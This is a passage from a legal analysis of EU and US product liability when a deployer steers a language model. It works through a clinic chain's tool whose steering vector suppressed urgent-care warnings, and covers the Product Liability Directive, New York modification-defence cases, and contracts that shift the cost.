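A vector that cut correct warnings from 95% to 85% would meet both conditions, unless the manufacturer had planned for it. One that only shortened the drafts might meet the first but not the second. The recitals are looser, because under them a change in the product's risk profile is enough on its own. The article should prevail where the two differ.

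The chain in the example built its own drafting tool. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or puts their own name on one, so the chain is the tool's manufacturer from its first use, with or without the vector. This holds without relying on Article 8(2). The downloaded model is a component of the tool, and its developer is also liable if the model itself was defective and made the tool defective.

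The developer may fall outside the Directive, which excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally qualify. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its other services is a harder case, because supply can be commercial even if it is free. Where the exclusion applies, the European Parliament and Council expect the company that builds the software into its product to be liable for the software's defects also. A deployer that uses a free model can therefore be liable for flaws that it didn't create and had little chance of finding.

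Article 11 lists the defences, and the defendant has to prove them. These are the ones most relevant to steering:

| Defence | Who can use it | How it might apply to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The defect probably arose after the product was released | Any manufacturer | Helps the developer if its unsteered model included the warning |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time | Any manufacturer | Weak for the chain, because a test on 200 urgent messages would have revealed it |
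| The defect came from the design of the whole product, or from instructions by that product's manufacturer | Maker of a component | Helps the developer, because the chain designed the tool and chose the vector |
| The defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect | Whoever modified the product | Of little use for a vector, which affects the calculations in every later layer |

The last defence suits physical products better than language models. A workshop that fits a new motor to a lawnmower can show that the old handle caused the injury. A chain that steered a purchased tool could use the defence if the fault lay in, say, the software that retrieves patients' records, but it would find it hard to identify a separate "part" of the steered model itself.

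### Whether a developer has consented to steering

Article 8(2) applies only to changes outside the "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes a modification itself, authorises or consents to someone else making it, or can supply software updates. A manufacturer can't escape liability for a substantial modification within its control by showing that the defect arose after the product's release.

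Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another company's component "merely by providing for the technical possibility", or by failing to prohibit it. The recitals contain no matching limit for modifications, but a developer that sells a steering interface might argue that a slider is likewise only a technical possibility.

A developer that sells a steering interface also does much more than make steering possible. It charges customers for the ability to steer, applies the vector on its own servers, and can withdraw access at any time. Consent seems clear when the customer uses a ready-made vector at a strength the developer offers. If the customer uploads its own vector, a court could reasonably find no consent, because the developer has agreed to steering in general but may know nothing about this particular change. The developer would still have control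 in the other sense, because it can update the hosted model.

Courts will probably not treat an open licence as putting every modification within the developer's control. A licence such as Apache 2.0 expressly permits anyone to modify the software, so read literally, it authorises every change in advance. On that reading, people who modify openly licensed models would never become manufacturers under Article 8(2), and a commercial developer could be responsible for changes it never heard of. But a copyright licence means that the developer won't sue over a change, which is different from adopting the change as part of its own product.

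### Uneven national laws

The Directive works through national laws, and many countries were late in adopting them. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the three member states that had finished. Twelve others had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in the remaining five.

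Germany has since passed its own law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Its parliament had scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Sweden will be slightly late, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027 and a vote planned for 25 November (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). In Austria, the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

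These delays matter to patients because a directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until a country has turned it into national law. A patient in a country that is late to do so would have to sue under its existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

National rules will still differ after every country has implemented the Directive, although it generally forbids stricter or milder national rules. Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered, which the Directive allows. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for injured people to rely on a presumption in technically complex cases. Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits this.

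### Should a new provider also be the new manufacturer?

Hacker and Holweg propose that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act by modifying a model should also be its new manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. Their argument starts from Article 4(18) of the Directive, which refers to product safety law. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has its own test for substantial modifications, but Hacker and Holweg consider the AI Act more specific and therefore decisive for AI. They add that it would make no sense to have one test for AI inside a consumer product and another for all other AI.

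The link works well for high-risk systems. A company that makes such a system riskier, even with a small vector, can become both its new provider and its new manufacturer.

For general-purpose models, who is liable depends on which test determines who is a provider. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, which also considers consequences, a small but dangerous change could make the modifier both provider and manufacturer. Under the Commission's compute threshold, the clinic chain is not a provider, so if provider and manufacturer status were strictly linked, it would not be the model's manufacturer either. The developer could then avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release, which would leave nobody liable for the modified model as such.

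The best of several ways to close this gap is to treat every new provider as a new manufacturer, while still allowing a modifier below the compute threshold to become a manufacturer under the Directive's own two conditions. The Directive's wording supports this, because those conditions apply when product safety "rules" set no threshold, and the Commission's figure comes only from non-binding guidelines. The two laws also have different purposes. A compute threshold may be a sensible way to decide who has to write documentation, but it has little to do with who should pay for an injury.

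A patient can also often sue over the complete product instead of the model. The patient could sue the clinic chain this way because it built the drafting tool. This claim is weaker against a company that only modifies a model and passes it on, although such a company would be a manufacturer if it released the modified model under its own name. Orrick point out that a similar exception for own-name products could make a company the provider under the AI Act. For other changes below the threshold, they think the guidelines implicitly leave the original provider responsible for compliance. Even if they are right, that regulatory responsibility wouldn't by itself make the original model defective.

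Finally, national tort law still applies. Hacker and Holweg think anyone who customises a model must take reasonable precautions and monitor the result, whatever the AI Act requires. But the patient would usually have to prove carelessness, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that was meant to make such claims easier. In October, Jahangir (2026) discussed renewed calls for legislation with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

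### The modification defence in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and two New York cases are closely relevant to steering. *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980) concerned a plastic-moulding machine. The manufacturer had fitted a safety gate that kept workers' hands away from the moulds. The employer cut a hole in the gate to suit its production process, and a worker reached through the hole and injured his hand. A jury found the manufacturer 40% responsible.

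New York's highest court dismissed the claim against the manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design defect if someone substantially alters the product after it leaves the manufacturer's hands and the alteration causes the injury. This is true even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. The employer was in the best position to keep the gate intact, just as the clinic chain was in the best position to keep the model cautious.

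The defence has an exception. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately designed it for use without the guard. A steering interface resembles the forklift more than the moulding machine, since its purpose is to let customers change how the model behaves. The resemblance is strongest if the interface lets customers reduce the model's caution.

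*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) limited the defence in another way. A 17-year-old shop worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that customers did this, but the grinder carried no warning against using it without the guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about foreseeable alterations, even when the modification defence defeats a claim about the design. Adding a warning costs far less than designing a machine that nobody can alter, and the manufacturer is often the first to learn what customers are doing. The duty does not apply if the danger is obvious or the injured person already knows about it. The jury put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the shop.

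The side effects of steering are much less obvious than the danger of a missing guard. An engineer who adds a vector for shorter or more confident replies may not know that it could also affect the model's warnings, while a developer that follows the research can foresee this. The developer could explain the risk in a paragraph of the model's documentation with almost no effort. The *Liriano* rule therefore seems to fit AI models well, though it may encourage developers to publish long lists of vague warnings that few deployers read.

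Other states may be less favourable to manufacturers. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio decision that recognised that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. Under that approach, a patient could argue that a developer should have made its model's warnings harder to remove. It is unclear whether anyone knows how to do this for a model that people can download and alter freely.

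### Suppliers further up the chain

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether the supplier of an underlying model can be liable for another company's product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with chatbots on Character.AI, died by suicide. She argued, among other things, that Google had supplied a component of the product.

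American law normally makes a component's supplier liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the component claim against Google to continue because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She also treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

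The ruling is weak evidence about who would eventually win. The judge had to assume that the alleged facts were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible. Still, by the judge's reasoning, a developer that publishes weights and has no further contact with the clinic doesn't participate in building the tool, but one that runs the model, supplies the vectors and helps the chain's engineers choose a strength might.

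Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" means the law covers a deployer that steers a model. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and other people's fault, so a developer could argue that the deployer's steering vector caused the harm.

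The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability rules for AI. As introduced, it would make a deployer liable as if it were the developer when the deployer substantially modifies or intentionally misuses a system and harm results. The bill has no compute threshold, so a small vector wouldn't be exempt just because it takes little compute. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

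Until then, deployers must work out their liability from cases about machine guards and grinders. One option Williams and colleagues considered is for governments to clarify how tort law applies to those who modify models, which would be useful even without new duties.

### Proving that the vector caused the harm

The clinic chain can rerun the patient's message many times on the base model and the steered one to measure how often each omits the warning.

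Suppose the base model omits the warning in a share b of its replies and the steered model omits it in a larger share s. The vector is then responsible for at least this fraction of the steered model's omissions:

(s − b) / s

If the base model omits the warning in 6% of replies and the steered model omits it in 69%, the share of the steered model's omissions attributable to steering is 0.63 / 0.69, or about 91%. An American court normally asks whether it is more likely than not that steering caused the omission, and 91% would easily meet that standard.

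A vaguer message could make the answer much less certain. If the shares are 40% and 60%, the formula gives a minimum of one third, which is below one half. But an expert could also say that the base model would probably have included the warning this time, because it does so in 60% of its replies. Reruns alone can't settle the difference, because nobody can observe what the base model would have written on that occasion, and the answer depends on how the expert assumes the random choices of the two versions are related.

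Even an exact rerun of the original request shows only what caused the omission. The patient still has to show that a warning would have led her to seek help sooner and that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the patient has to show that the drafting tool as a whole was defective, but she doesn't have to separate the vector's effect from the base model's. The rerun therefore matters more to the two companies than to her. The chain needs it if it wants the developer to share the cost, and the developer needs it to show that its own model was safe when released.

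Once she has made her claim plausible, the Directive also lets a court order the chain to disclose relevant evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in an understandable form. If the chain refuses to hand over its steering settings, the court must presume that the tool was defective. In technically complex cases, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The Directive specifies that she needn't explain how the AI system works. The chain can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

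A chain that never recorded its settings has no record to disclose, which could help it if nothing required it to keep one. But a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that safety law requires, and the AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems. The chain would also lack its best evidence against the developer.

### Moving the cost by contract

Companies can agree in advance who will bear the cost of a claim, usually through an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Orrick suggests that a model's provider require the customer to cover any regulatory fine that results from the customer's breach, and to repay the cost of updating the model's documentation. A similar indemnity could cover compensation to injured people. Orrick also suggests limiting which modifications the customer may make.

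Such clauses don't affect the patient. Under the Directive, companies can't use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, and a court can hold each of several companies liable for the full damage. Suppose her loss is €400,000 and the developer's fair share is a quarter. If both companies are liable, she can collect the full €400,000 from the developer, which must then recover €300,000 from the chain. If the chain is insolvent, the developer bears that loss, whatever the contract says. Developers therefore have good reason to check a customer's insurance as well as the contract. Reed Smith advise companies to review both their supply contracts and their own insurance.

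The Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover its costs from a micro or small enterprise that supplied a defective software component. If such a firm trained the clinic's adapter and the chain signed this waiver, the chain would bear the cost of the adapter's defects. Small suppliers have an obvious reason to ask for the waiver, and a clinic's purchasing staff may not realise how much they are giving up.

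Indemnities are difficult to combine with open licences. To qualify for the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, a developer must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission accepts reasonable safety-related restrictions, but Orrick warn that other contractual terms could put the exemptions at risk.

### The clinic's patient

Suppose the chain's tool entered service in January 2027 in an EU country that had adopted the new rules. The developer published the weights commercially, so the Directive applies to it. In reruns, the base model nearly always includes the warning in its reply to the patient's message, while the steered model usually omits it. For the United States, assume New York law applies.

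| Facts | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, no warning from the developer | Chain liable, developer probably not | Chain mainly liable, developer perhaps for a small share |
| Downloaded weights, clear warning | No change | Chain liable, developer very probably not |
| Steering interface, chain's own vector, no warning | Chain liable, developer possibly | Chain mainly liable, developer more exposed than with downloaded weights |
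| Steering interface, developer's ready-made vector, no warning | Both probably liable | Both probably liable |
| Steering interface, developer's ready-made vector, clear warning | Both probably still liable to the patient | Chain mainly liable, developer perhaps for the design |

If the chain downloaded the weights, it is liable in the EU as the tool's manufacturer, even if its engineers were careful. The developer can argue that its model was safe when released and that the chain designed the tool. In the United States, the patient would probably sue the chain for negligence, because strict product liability generally doesn't apply to providers of medical services. Her case would be strong because the chain changed how its tool answered patients without checking how the tool handled urgent messages. The developer could use the *Robinson* defence against a claim about the model's design,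 but not against a claim that it should have warned the chain.

A warning from the developer changes the American result more than the European one. The developer might warn that steering can remove safety advice, and that deployers should test urgent cases before using a steered model with patients. Such a warning would largely answer a claim under *Liriano*. In the EU, the developer's defence is that its unsteered model wasn't defective, so it doesn't depend on the warning.

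If the chain uploads the same vector to a steering interface instead, the developer loses some protection in both places. In the EU, the developer probably can't argue that the defect arose after release, because it controls the hosted model. It can still argue that the defect came from the chain's instructions, and "apply this vector at a strength of 0.5" looks very much like an instruction. In New York, the patient would compare the interface to the forklift with the removable guard. She could also argue that the developer had a continuing relationship with the chain and could easily have displayed a warning next to the slider.

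The developer is most exposed to liability if it supplied the vector. Suppose the chain chose a setting called "less hedging", which removed urgent warnings, and the developer had never checked how the setting affected medical advice. The fault would be in the developer's component even though the chain chose the setting, and the patient could probably recover damages from either company.

Adding a warning to the ready-made setting wouldn't necessarily protect the developer from liability in the EU, because under the recitals a developer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The warning would help the developer more in a later dispute with the chain, which could hardly expect the developer to bear most of the cost if it had ignored clear advice to test the setting.
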